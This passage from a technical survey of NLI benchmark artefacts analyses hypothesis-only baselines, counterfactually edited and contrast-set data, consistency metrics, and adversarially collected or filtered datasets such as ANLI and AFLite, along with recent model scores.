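In the same experiment, all eight models could use cues when other information was missing, but they also scored between 93% and 98% on complete items without cues. Relying on cues in damaged inputs therefore does not mean that a model cannot do inference. Some models used the cues even though the researchers had not trained them on MultiNLI. From the hypotheses alone, OLMo 3 32B retained 39% of its above-chance performance, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 55%. That is as good as fastText, which Gururangan and colleagues had trained on hundreds of thousands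 of MultiNLI hypotheses.

A low score from a model that was not trained on the dataset is harder to interpret, because the model has had no chance to learn cues peculiar to that dataset. For example, the low hypothesis-only scores in *SEA-NLI* come from general-purpose models, and a classifier trained on the same hypotheses might still have found cues.

Cues do not fully explain how well models perform without the premise. GPT-4o retained 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI from the hypotheses alone, compared with 26% on MultiNLI, even though ANLI has weaker hypothesis cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not explain this result, but many ANLI items are about facts from Wikipedia, which GPT-4o may already know. They found signs of such knowledge on BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions with evidence passages. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always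 giving the majority answer, so the wording contained no obvious cue. Yet without the passages, five language models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well they ranked "yes" questions above "no" questions.

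## Why edited items raise or lower the baseline

A hypothesis-only classifier makes the same prediction after a premise edit like those of Srikanth and Rudinger, because its input stays the same. Its score on edited data therefore depends on which sentence people edited and which items count towards the score.

### Items that share a hypothesis

Suppose a hypothesis contradicts one premise, and someone writes a new premise that entails it. A hypothesis-only classifier gives both items the same label, so it gets at most one of them right. If every item in a test set belongs to such a pair, no hypothesis-only rule can score above 50%, however strong the cues in the hypotheses are. If each hypothesis occurs equally often with each of the three labels, every hypothesis-only rule gets exactly one third of the items right.

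Most edited data are a mixture. If a share c of the items belong to pairs and the baseline's accuracy on the rest is a, its overall score cannot exceed

$$(1-c)\,a + 0.5\,c$$

If the edited items come in triples with one item per label, the 0.5c term becomes c/3. The table shows the ceiling for a baseline that scores 70% on ordinary items.

| Share of items in pairs or triples | Ceiling with pairs (%) | Ceiling with triples (%) |
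|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 25% | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 51.7 |
| 75% | 55.0 | 42.5 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 33.3 |

Adding a modest number of edited pairs to a dataset lowers the baseline only a little. Even when half of the items are in pairs, the baseline can reach 60% accuracy, far above the one third from always giving the same label when labels are balanced.

A trained classifier usually scores below the ceiling for pairs, because its answer sometimes matches neither label. Suppose it gets 70% of the original items right, and the editors pick the new label at random from the other two. After the edit, it gets all of those items wrong and about half of the remaining 30% right, so its average over the pairs is (70 + 15)/2, or 42.5%.

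Researchers have used the same design in other tasks. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) presents 956 claim-evidence pairs based on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) explains that each claim and each piece of evidence appears with both labels, supported and refuted. A rule that reads only the claims therefore gets half of the full set right.

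When the labels are crossed, cues in the repeated part stop helping, but cues that combine both parts can still help. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) gives an example from a task in which a model chooses the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. For every item, the experimenters added a copy with the claim negated and the correct choice reversed, so "Google is not a harmful monopoly" became "Google is a harmful monopoly". Cues in the assumptions alone no longer helped, but models trained on the negated data still beat random guessing. The paper attributes this to regularities across claims and assumptions.

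### Why a score of zero is not guessing

The baseline can fall much further if the original items are not scored. Suppose a researcher selects the items that a hypothesis-only baseline gets right, changes each premise so that the label changes, and scores only the edited items. The baseline gives the same answers as before, and all of them are now wrong, so its accuracy is 0%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

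The selection and the edits produce this zero, however strong or weak the cues are. Random answers would also score zero if the researcher kept only the items where those answers were right and then edited the items to change their labels. The baseline's answers are not random, though, because each one correctly rules out a label. On a two-label dataset, reversing all the answers would score 100%.

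Srikanth and Rudinger edited only items that their hypothesis-only model or a word-sequence classifier had labelled correctly, and they describe partial-input models as failing on the edited items "by design". Low scores from such models do not show that the edits removed the cues from the hypotheses, because the cues are still there but predict the old labels.

The fact-checking results need the same caution. The 2019 paper on debiasing tested its models only on the generated pairs, and all scored below 60%. Without the original pairs, the claims are no longer balanced, so a rule that does well on FEVER's claims can score below 50%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that BERT's score fell from 85.6% to 55.1% on the symmetric test, and a much smaller model's fell from 69.4% to 43.1%. The smaller model did worse than guessing between two labels, as expected if misleading cues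 produced many of its answers.

If a researcher edits all the original items, and not just those the baseline gets right, the score is predictable too. Let the baseline have accuracy a on the originals, and let each hypothesis receive two new premises, one for each of the other labels. Where the baseline was right, it gets both new items wrong. Where it was wrong, its answer matches exactly one of the two new labels. Its accuracy on the edited items is therefore

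$$\frac{1-a}{2}$$

A baseline with 69% accuracy on the original items should score 15.5% on the edited items. A baseline that is more accurate on the original items scores lower on the edited ones.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected edits that allow a check of this prediction. Counterfactually augmented data combine original items with versions that people have changed just enough to make another label correct. Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 items from SNLI, with balanced labels, and asked workers on Mechanical Turk to edit them in two ways:

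- **Edited premises.** Workers kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. For example, "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" follows from a premise about an elderly woman pushing a wheelchair. It became neutral when a worker changed "woman" in the premise to "person".
- **Edited hypotheses.** Workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice. For a premise about a man with glasses, "The man has no glasses" is a contradiction. One worker changed it to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and another version says "The man wears bifocals" for neutral.

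Three other workers checked each new item, and Kaushik and colleagues settled any disagreements. They kept an original item only if all four of its edits were valid, and so discarded about 9% of the data. The test data contain 800 items with edited premises and 800 with edited hypotheses.

They then trained the recurrent network of Poliak and colleagues on hypotheses alone. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

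| Training hypotheses | Original items | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses | Both edited sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 from SNLI | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 | 34.3 |
| 8,300 from SNLI | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 | 33.6 |
| 8,300 original and edited | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 | 34.5 |
| 6,600 edited only | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 34.2 |
| None (constant answer) | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

The network trained on all of SNLI scores 15.4% on the edited premises, almost exactly the predicted 15.5%. The prediction is also close for the network trained on 8,300 SNLI hypotheses (19.9% predicted, 20.5% observed). It is less accurate for the mixed training data (28.0% against 25.8%), perhaps because the columns do not come from exactly the same test items or training runs.

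In the last column, the 34.3% for the network trained on all of SNLI averages its scores on two halves of the data. The network scores 15.4% on one half, where the cues point to the wrong labels, and 53.2% on the other, where they still point to the right ones. These two large effects cancel in the average, so 34.3% does not mean that the edited data contain no usable cues.

Training on the mixture also weakens the baseline. Three of the five versions of each item share a hypothesis but have different labels, so they give the network conflicting evidence about the words in it. With the same number of training hypotheses, accuracy on the original items falls from 60.2% to 44.0%. The SNLI-trained network scores 53.2% on the edited hypotheses, so they contain cues, but the network trained only on edited items does no better than a constant answer on any test set.

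Kaushik and colleagues also tested BERT on the full inputs. After training on all of SNLI, it scored 90.4% on the original items, 74.3% on the edited hypotheses and 54.3% on the edited premises. BERT must be using the premise in many of the edited-premise items, because a hypothesis-only classifier gets so few of them right. Its larger drop on these items is consistent with hypothesis cues that favour the wrong label, but the items may also be harder for other reasons. With 8,300 training items, replacing ordinary SNLI data with a mixture of original and edited items raised BERT's score on the edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its score on the original items from 77.8% to 73.5%.

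### Edits to the hypothesis can bring in new cues

The 50% ceiling does not apply when people edit the hypothesis, because the classifier then receives a different input and can change its answer. In the example about glasses, the edit that turns the contradiction into an entailment also removes the word "no", so a classifier that associates "no" with contradiction can get both versions right.

Workers who edit a hypothesis write a sentence to fit a given label, as SNLI's original workers did. That would explain why the network trained on SNLI keeps more than half of its advantage over a constant answer on the edited hypotheses (18.6 of 34.3 points). The edited hypotheses seem to have weaker cues, or at least cues that differ more from SNLI's.

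Editing can still strengthen an individual cue. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes an extreme case in which editors turn every entailment into a non-entailment by adding a negation. A model could then label all these items just by looking for negation. The paper counted negation words and word overlap in Kaushik and colleagues' data and concluded that the edits had strengthened both cues. Models trained on the edited data also did worse on items in which negation does not signal a contradiction.

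Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found a similar weakness. They trained RoBERTa separately on 8,300 original and edited items, 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, and only the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. One of their tests adds "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. The model trained on the edited data did worse than both others, including the one trained only on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the association between negation and contradiction, but did not test that explanation directly.

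Editing can also produce fewer cues than writing from scratch. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had a team of professional annotators create hypotheses in several ways, with 8,500 training items for each. In one version, the three text boxes were empty. In another, each box already held a copy of the premise, which the annotator changed to fit the label. A third version filled the boxes with a similar sentence from Wikipedia. RoBERTa, trained on hypotheses alone, scored as follows:

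| Starting text | Hypothesis only (%) | Premise and hypothesis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | 57.9 | 84.8 |
| A similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.5 |
| A copy of the premise | 40.4 | 82.9 |

The validation sets may have had as few as 300 items, so each score could have a margin of error of several points, but a gap of 17.5 points is too large to be chance. Noisier labels cannot explain the gap either, because the full-input scores fell by only about two points. When writers started with empty boxes, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. The link between negation and contradiction almost disappeared when they started with copies of the premise, probably because the three hypotheses then start from the same words, so most words occur under all three labels.

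This comparison slightly favours the edited versions, because the annotators wrote them after the version with empty boxes, when they had received more feedback. Although the edited versions had fewer cues, models that trained first on one of these datasets and then on eight other language tasks did best when the first dataset's hypotheses had been written in empty boxes.

### How often the label should change

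Whether edits remove a cue depends partly on how often they change the label. Take a dataset with two labels, and suppose that a share q of the items containing some word have the first label. If editors leave the word in place but change the label of a share s of those items, the new share with the first label is

$$q' = q(1-s) + (1-q)s$$

Let q be 80%. If the editors always change the label, q′ is 20%, so the word is just as informative as before but predicts the other label. If they change it half the time, q′ is 50%, and the word alone gives no information about the label.

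Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, prove a more general version of this result that also allows edits to add or remove words. They recommend that about half of the edits change the label, independently of which words the editors change. Their proof assumes that edits to different words are independent. They admit this is unrealistic for human writing, so they offer the result as a guideline.

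In the edited items for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the label changed in 43% of the edits for the median word, and almost no words in the edited questions had a statistically detectable link to the answer. In those for IMDb, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, every edit changed the label, and words were as strongly associated with labels as before the edits.

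The recommendation applies to edited items that stand alone. When the originals stay in the dataset, always changing the label works better for words that the editors leave in place. In the example, the share is 80% in the originals and 20% in the edited items, so the combined share is 50%. The ceiling for pairs depends on this balance, which is lost if someone scores only the edited items.

### Contrast sets and scores for whole groups

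Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose instead scoring edited items in contrast sets, which are small groups of variations on one test item, usually with different labels. They recommend that a dataset's creators write these variations without checking how a model responds, and keep the edits small enough to preserve any artefacts. They made contrast sets for ten datasets, not including SNLI or MultiNLI. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes.

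They report ordinary accuracy and contrast consistency, which is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and all the edited items right. The table shows four of their two-label datasets. In Perspectrum, a model decides whether an opinion supports a claim, and in NLVR2, it decides whether a sentence is true of two images.

| Dataset | Model | Original items (%) | Edited items (%) | Consistency (%) |
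|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Perspectrum | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

These scores come from models that received the full input, but the design also determines what a partial-input baseline would score. In one Perspectrum example, the editors changed the claim that pupils should wear uniforms to the claim that schools should ban them, and left the opinion unchanged. A classifier that receives only the opinion gives the same answer for both versions, so it fails the set. If all the sets were like this, its accuracy could still reach 50%, but its consistency would be zero. A classifier that always predicts the same label also fails every set that contains more than one label.

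The chance level is lower for consistency than for accuracy, and it falls as sets get larger. In IMDb and Perspectrum, where each set is a pair, guessing between two labels gets both items right 25% of the time. NLVR2 has about three items per set, counting the original, so guessing would get them all right about 12% of the time. BoolQ has nearly six, so guessing would hardly ever succeed. LXMERT's 30.1% consistency on NLVR2 is therefore better than it looks, and RoBERTa's 59.0% on BoolQ is further above chance than its accuracy suggests.

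Models may score lower on edited items because the edits made the items harder or less clear. To check, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had people who had not written the edits answer at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets. Human accuracy fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on Perspectrum, much less than the models' accuracy did. It fell by 6.8 points on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, so greater difficulty may explain part of the models' losses there.

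### Variants that keep the label

Edits that preserve the label should not weaken a hypothesis-only baseline. The baseline can score higher than on the original data if the items suitable for editing have less balanced labels. This happened in *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025), which tests whether NLI models still give the correct answer after small changes in wording.

The researchers started with original items, called seeds, and replaced a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both premise and hypothesis. For example, they changed "yellow" to "teenage" in an item whose premise describes a yellow dog running in a field and whose hypothesis places the yellow dog outdoors. The replacements came from language models such as BERT, which predict missing words. Each replacement had to belong to the same word class as the original word, not already appear in the item, and be at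 least as probable as the original word in both sentences. They kept only seeds with at least 20 variants.

In a final check of 100 SNLI variants, one of the researchers rated 91 as good for fluency and reasoning combined, and found none whose original label had become wrong. Mistaken labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the models' difficulty.

The selection changed the label frequencies. Of the 2,222 SNLI seeds, 49% are entailments, 30% neutral and 20% contradictions. Always answering "entailment", the most frequent label in SNLI's training data, therefore scores about 49% instead of 34%. Requiring a shared word favours entailments slightly. Entailments make up 38% of the SNLI test items that share a noun, and 50% of those that also have enough suitable replacements.

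Among the MultiNLI seeds from the training genres, 44% are entailments and 30% are contradictions. The strict majority-label baseline always answers "contradiction" on MultiNLI, so it would score 30% on these seeds, compared with 44% for always answering "entailment".

Zgreabăn and colleagues report that hypothesis-only classifiers score 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI variants. They compare these scores with 33% for random guessing and conclude that substantial artefacts remain. The classifiers beat random guessing by 24 points on SNLI and 18 on MultiNLI, but they beat always giving the most common label by only 8 and 7. These smaller gains could understate the use of cues, because a classifier trained on balanced data has not learned that entailments are unusually common in the variants. Accuracy averaged over the three labels would be a better measure than either comparison,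 because any constant answer scores 33% on it.

### A constant answer is perfectly consistent

To measure consistency, Zgreabăn and colleagues use seed-variant accuracy. They choose a threshold t and count a seed as correct only if the model labels at least that share of its variants correctly:

$$SV(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[r_i \ge t\right]$$

Here N is the number of seeds, r_i is the share of seed i's variants that the model gets right, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A threshold of 60%, for instance, requires 12 correct answers out of 20.

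A constant answer gets either all of a seed's variants right or none, because they share one label. On SNLI, always answering "entailment" therefore scores 49% at every threshold above zero. A constant answer also gets a perfect score on any test that penalises only changed predictions. For example, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (Arakelyan, 2024) measures how often NLI models change their label when the hypothesis is reworded but keeps its meaning. Consistency on such a test has to be read together with accuracy.

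Zgreabăn and colleagues tested 17 models trained on NLI data and two general language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models were about as accurate on individual variants as on the seeds, but did worse on the stricter measure, seed-variant accuracy. The threshold at which seed-variant accuracy equalled seed accuracy was around 50% for most models, and the highest was 58%, for a version of BERT on MultiNLI. At thresholds of 60% and above, seed-variant accuracy was significantly lower than seed accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the models generalise poorly.

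The fall at high thresholds shows that the models are inconsistent, but the matching threshold is a poor measure of how inconsistent they are. SV(t) never rises as the threshold increases, and if all seeds have the same number of variants, its average over thresholds from 0 to 1 equals ordinary accuracy on the variants. If a model is about equally accurate on seeds and variants, its SV(t) must therefore start at or above its seed accuracy and end at or below it, and the matching threshold will often be somewhere in the middle.

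The table compares two invented models against a constant answer on 100 seeds. Each model is assumed to be as accurate on the seeds as on the variants.

| | Model A | Model B | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds with all variants right | 88 | 80 | 49 |
| Seeds with half the variants right | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Seeds with no variants right | 8 | 0 | 51 |
| Accuracy on variants | 90% | 90% | 49% |
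| Seed-variant accuracy, thresholds up to 50% | 92% | 100% | 49% |
| Seed-variant accuracy, thresholds above 50% | 88% | 80% | 49% |
| Matching threshold | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Model B is inconsistent on five times as many seeds as Model A, yet both have a matching threshold of 50%. The constant answer has a matching threshold of 100%, the value that Zgreabăn and colleagues associate with perfect generalisation. Reporting seed-variant accuracy at a threshold of 100% beside ordinary accuracy separates all three. Model A has 88% seed-variant accuracy and 90% ordinary accuracy, Model B has 80% and 90%, and the constant answer has 49% on both.

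## Data collected or filtered to defeat a model

In adversarially collected data, unlike in contrast sets, writers see how a model answers each item, and only items that it gets wrong enter the test set. The main example in NLI is ANLI. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) say they wanted a benchmark that would last longer than its predecessors and expose models that rely on artefacts.

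### How people wrote ANLI

The collection ran for three rounds, each with four steps:

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but might mislead the model.
2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability of each label. If the model chooses the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
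3. If the model chooses a different label, two other people label the pair, with a third to break a tie. The item counts as a verified error only if two of them agree with the writer.
4. After the round, the researchers train a stronger model on the old and new data and start again with new passages.

One passage, for example, contrasts melee weapons, which are used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. A worker given the target label "contradiction" wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model labelled "entailment".

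| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, FEVER and round 1 | The same and round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Verified errors among all hypotheses | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

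The development and test sets contain only verified errors, but the training sets also include attempts that failed to mislead the model. Judging by the error rates, verified errors make up about 6% of the training items.

Nie and colleagues balanced the labels in the test sets, so any constant answer scores about one third. The most common label in the training data is "neutral", at 42% of items, so the majority-label baseline always predicts it. This is correct for 33.3% of the test items in rounds 1 and 2 and 33.5% in round 3.

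### Old cues fail, but new ones remain

The table shows RoBERTa's 2019 scores, in percent, with and without the premises. "All" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI together. The MultiNLI scores are for development items from the training genres.

| Input | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | SNLI, MultiNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
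| Hypothesis only | ANLI | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| Hypothesis only | All | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Premise and hypothesis | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| Premise and hypothesis | ANLI | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| Premise and hypothesis | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier scores 71.8% on SNLI but no better than a constant answer on ANLI. The cues it learned no longer match the labels, probably because the target models had trained on the same datasets and learned the same cues. If a worker put "never" in a contradiction, the model would probably label it correctly, and the item would not reach the test set. In round 2, the classifier scores 29.4%, more than two standard errors below one third, so some old cues seem to predict the wrong label.

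However, ANLI's writers still left cues in their hypotheses. A classifier trained only on these hypotheses scores 51.9% on MultiNLI, where a constant answer scores about 35%, so the two datasets must share cues. The cues survive in ANLI's training data because most of the hypotheses there failed to mislead a model.

ANLI's test sets also have cues of their own. When trained only on ANLI, the hypothesis-only classifier beats a constant answer by 18 points in round 1, 9 in round 2 and 8 in round 3. These gains may understate the cues, because the classifier also learns that neutral items are common, which is false in the test sets. Most of the usable cues in rounds 2 and 3 seem to be simple, since the hypothesis-only classifier of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis does about as well as RoBERTa in those rounds using only single words and word pairs.

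Some cues may come from the habits of individual writers. Part of the ANLI test data comes from workers whose items never appear in the training data. RoBERTa with premises, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, scores 31.4% on this part and 31.1% on the whole test set. After training on all the data, including ANLI, it scores 49.7% and 53.7%. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but the gap appears only in models trained on ANLI, as one would expect if they had learned particular writers' habits.

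*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) found no hypothesis-only advantage on ANLI. Hypothesis-only versions of RoBERTa, trained on six datasets of about 2,700 to 6,600 items, all scored between 32.5% and 33.5% on ANLI's development sets.

The two sets of results are compatible, because none of the six training sets came from ANLI. Like the classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, these classifiers could detect only those cues in ANLI that also occur in other data. The training sets were also small, and Vania and colleagues warn that the scores may therefore not be very informative. Four of the six classifiers did no better than a constant answer on MultiNLI either. The other two scored 52.8% and 51.5% there, so they had learned some cues, but those cues did not help on ANLI.

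### Why models score below chance

Each target model scores far below one third on the round that people wrote to defeat it. The table gives the 2019 results in percent for models given both premise and hypothesis, including XLNet, another pretrained encoder.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, the target in round 1 | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
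| RoBERTa, the target in round 2 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, the target in round 3 | The same and round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| BERT | All | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scored 0.0% in round 1 because the test set excluded every hypothesis to which BERT gave the intended label, about 70% of those that workers wrote in that round. The hypothesis-only baseline's zero on edited items also results from how the test items were selected.

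The RoBERTa targets score above zero because each attempt went to one of several models, picked at random, and one model can be right where another was wrong. Their scores are still well below chance, as are BERT's in rounds 2 and 3, where it was not the target. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses common to a class of models.

Selection also helps to explain why RoBERTa, trained on all the data, barely beat the hypothesis-only version in later rounds. The premises added 24.1 points in round 1 but 2.6 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3, with a standard error of about two points for each difference. Nie and colleagues concluded that the items were too difficult for the best models of the time. They ruled out poor training data as the cause by showing that RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored about 86% on MultiNLI.

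But the comparison was unfair to the full-input model. In rounds 2 and 3, the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa models that saw the premises, not a hypothesis-only classifier. XLNet did better than RoBERTa in both rounds despite scoring lower on SNLI and MultiNLI. In round 3 it beat the hypothesis-only RoBERTa by 5.5 points, which is more than chance would explain. The premises were therefore useful, even though RoBERTa gained little from them.

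### Filtering out predictable items

Researchers can also select hard items from an existing dataset without asking anyone to write new ones. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a method for this called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI and other datasets. It works as follows:

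1. Train a model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn every other item into a list of numbers, its features.
2. Split these items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
3. For each item, calculate the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the most predictable items and repeat, until too few items exceed a chosen threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

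AFLite developed from the adversarial filtering behind SWAG, a 2018 dataset for commonsense inference. Language models generated SWAG's wrong answers, which were then filtered against a classifier. That approach requires a surplus of generated text and a newly trained model at every step, whereas AFLite computes the features only once. Le Bras and colleagues also point out that filtering generated answers can leave a different cue, because a classifier may learn to tell machine-written text from human text.

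AFLite's simple classifiers can only use patterns that its features represent, so items with other patterns may stay in the dataset. Le Bras and colleagues compared features from the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy in percent on SNLI before and after filtering.

| | Original | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
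| Classifier using only word-label PMI | 54.5 | 41.1 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| RoBERTa, premise and hypothesis | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| Human annotators | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Training items | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

All three filters weaken the links between single words and labels by about the same amount. The weaker filters leave more of the patterns that only a stronger model can use, so RoBERTa scores 78.9% after the ESIM filter but 62.6% after the RoBERTa filter. Its hypothesis-only score after the RoBERTa filter is still 48.5%, about 15 points above the score for always giving the same label if the labels stayed balanced. On MultiNLI, the RoBERTa filter lowers the hypothesis-only score from 60.3% to 44.4%.

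The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 items. But the human score also fell by 10 points. As in the hard subset of SNLI, wrong or debatable labels are probably overrepresented among the remaining items. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

One defence of filtering is that models trained on filtered data do better on some other tests. One of these is HANS, a set of artificial items designed to defeat rules such as "if the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, answer entailment". RoBERTa trained on 182,000 filtered SNLI items beat RoBERTa trained on the full dataset on all three kinds of HANS item, by 6, 18 and 17 points. However, the comparison used only items whose correct answer is "not entailed", so a model could improve just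 by answering "entailment" less often.

The results on ANLI are better evidence, since its test labels are balanced. After further training on each round, the model first trained on filtered data scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8%, compared with 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% for the model first trained on all of SNLI. On seven other measures, the differences were less than three points and neither model was consistently ahead.

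### Whether a target's errors make a good test

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that ordinary benchmarks contain artefacts and quickly become too easy. But they object to using items that defeat a particular model as the replacement. They argue that such items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test, since a new model can score well either by making fewer errors than the target or just by making different ones. If A is the target and B is a new model, then

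$$\text{B's score} = \frac{\text{items that A gets wrong and B gets right}}{\text{items that A gets wrong}}$$

Suppose that people write 1,000 valid items and keep the 200 that A gets wrong. The table compares A with two invented models.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 items | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on all items | Score on the 200 kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
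| B | 150 | 140 | 85% | 30% |
| C | 250 | 100 | 75% | 50% |

Of the three models, B is the best on the full set, but C is the best on the items that the target model, A, gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl warn that testing on such items rewards researchers for making a model different from the target instead of better, for instance by avoiding the target's pretraining data.

They also argue that selecting items a model gets wrong can remove whole skills from a test if the model has already mastered them. ANLI may be an example. Negation occurs in about 16% of MultiNLI's hypotheses, but in only 6% of those in ANLI's round 1 development set, which contains only items that a model trained on MultiNLI got wrong. The type of text may also contribute, since the share is 14% in round 3, which has more varied passages.

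Nie and colleagues' earlier case for adversarial collection answers part of this objection. They used several models as targets in rounds 2 and 3 so that writers would not exploit the quirks of a single one, and they suggest using more varied models in future. However, all the targets in those rounds were versions of RoBERTa, so this answers the objection only partly for ANLI itself. They also report SNLI and MultiNLI scores as well as ANLI scores, which makes it easier to notice if a model loses skills that its predecessors had. Their training data are useful whatever the merits of the test sets. When they replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same amount of ANLI data, its accuracy on ANLI rose sharply and its accuracy on ordinary items hardly changed.

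They also recorded how often people misled each model during collection, which largely avoids the selection problem because it counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. On Wikipedia passages, verified model errors fell from 18.3% of hypotheses in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 6.9% in round 3. This comparison resembles the adversarial competitions that Bowman and Dahl would accept, in which people try to defeat several systems and researchers compare how hard each one is to defeat. The rates are not fully comparable across rounds, though, because writers had more attempts per item after round 1.

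### ANLI scores in recent studies

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but ANLI remained difficult for language models for several years. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, with no special training on ANLI or on following instructions, on the round 3 development set. The models did poorly without examples in the prompt and much better with a few, but even the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, did not exceed 70%. Almost every ANLI item overlapped somewhat with the training data of two similar models, probably because the passages come from public sources, but Madaan and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the overlap raised the scores.

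In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported results for eight language models on the ANLI test sets. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rounds. For comparison, it includes the hypothesis-only RoBERTa from 2019 and their new test of the full-input version. Only the two RoBERTa models were trained specifically on ANLI.

| Model | Average accuracy on ANLI (%) |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 46.3 |
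| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 |

RoBERTa scored about 10 points higher than its hypothesis-only version. Grok 4.7 scored almost 32 points higher than that baseline, although on a smaller sample of items. Some low scores are partly due to a model choosing one label too often. In round 1, Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 56% of the items, although each label is correct for a third of them.

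After a correction for answer preferences, OLMo 3 32B scores 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3 without examples. It roughly matches RoBERTa's original 2019 score in round 1 and scores 12 points higher in rounds 2 and 3. Part of that gain may come from selection, because the last two rounds targeted RoBERTa, not OLMo.

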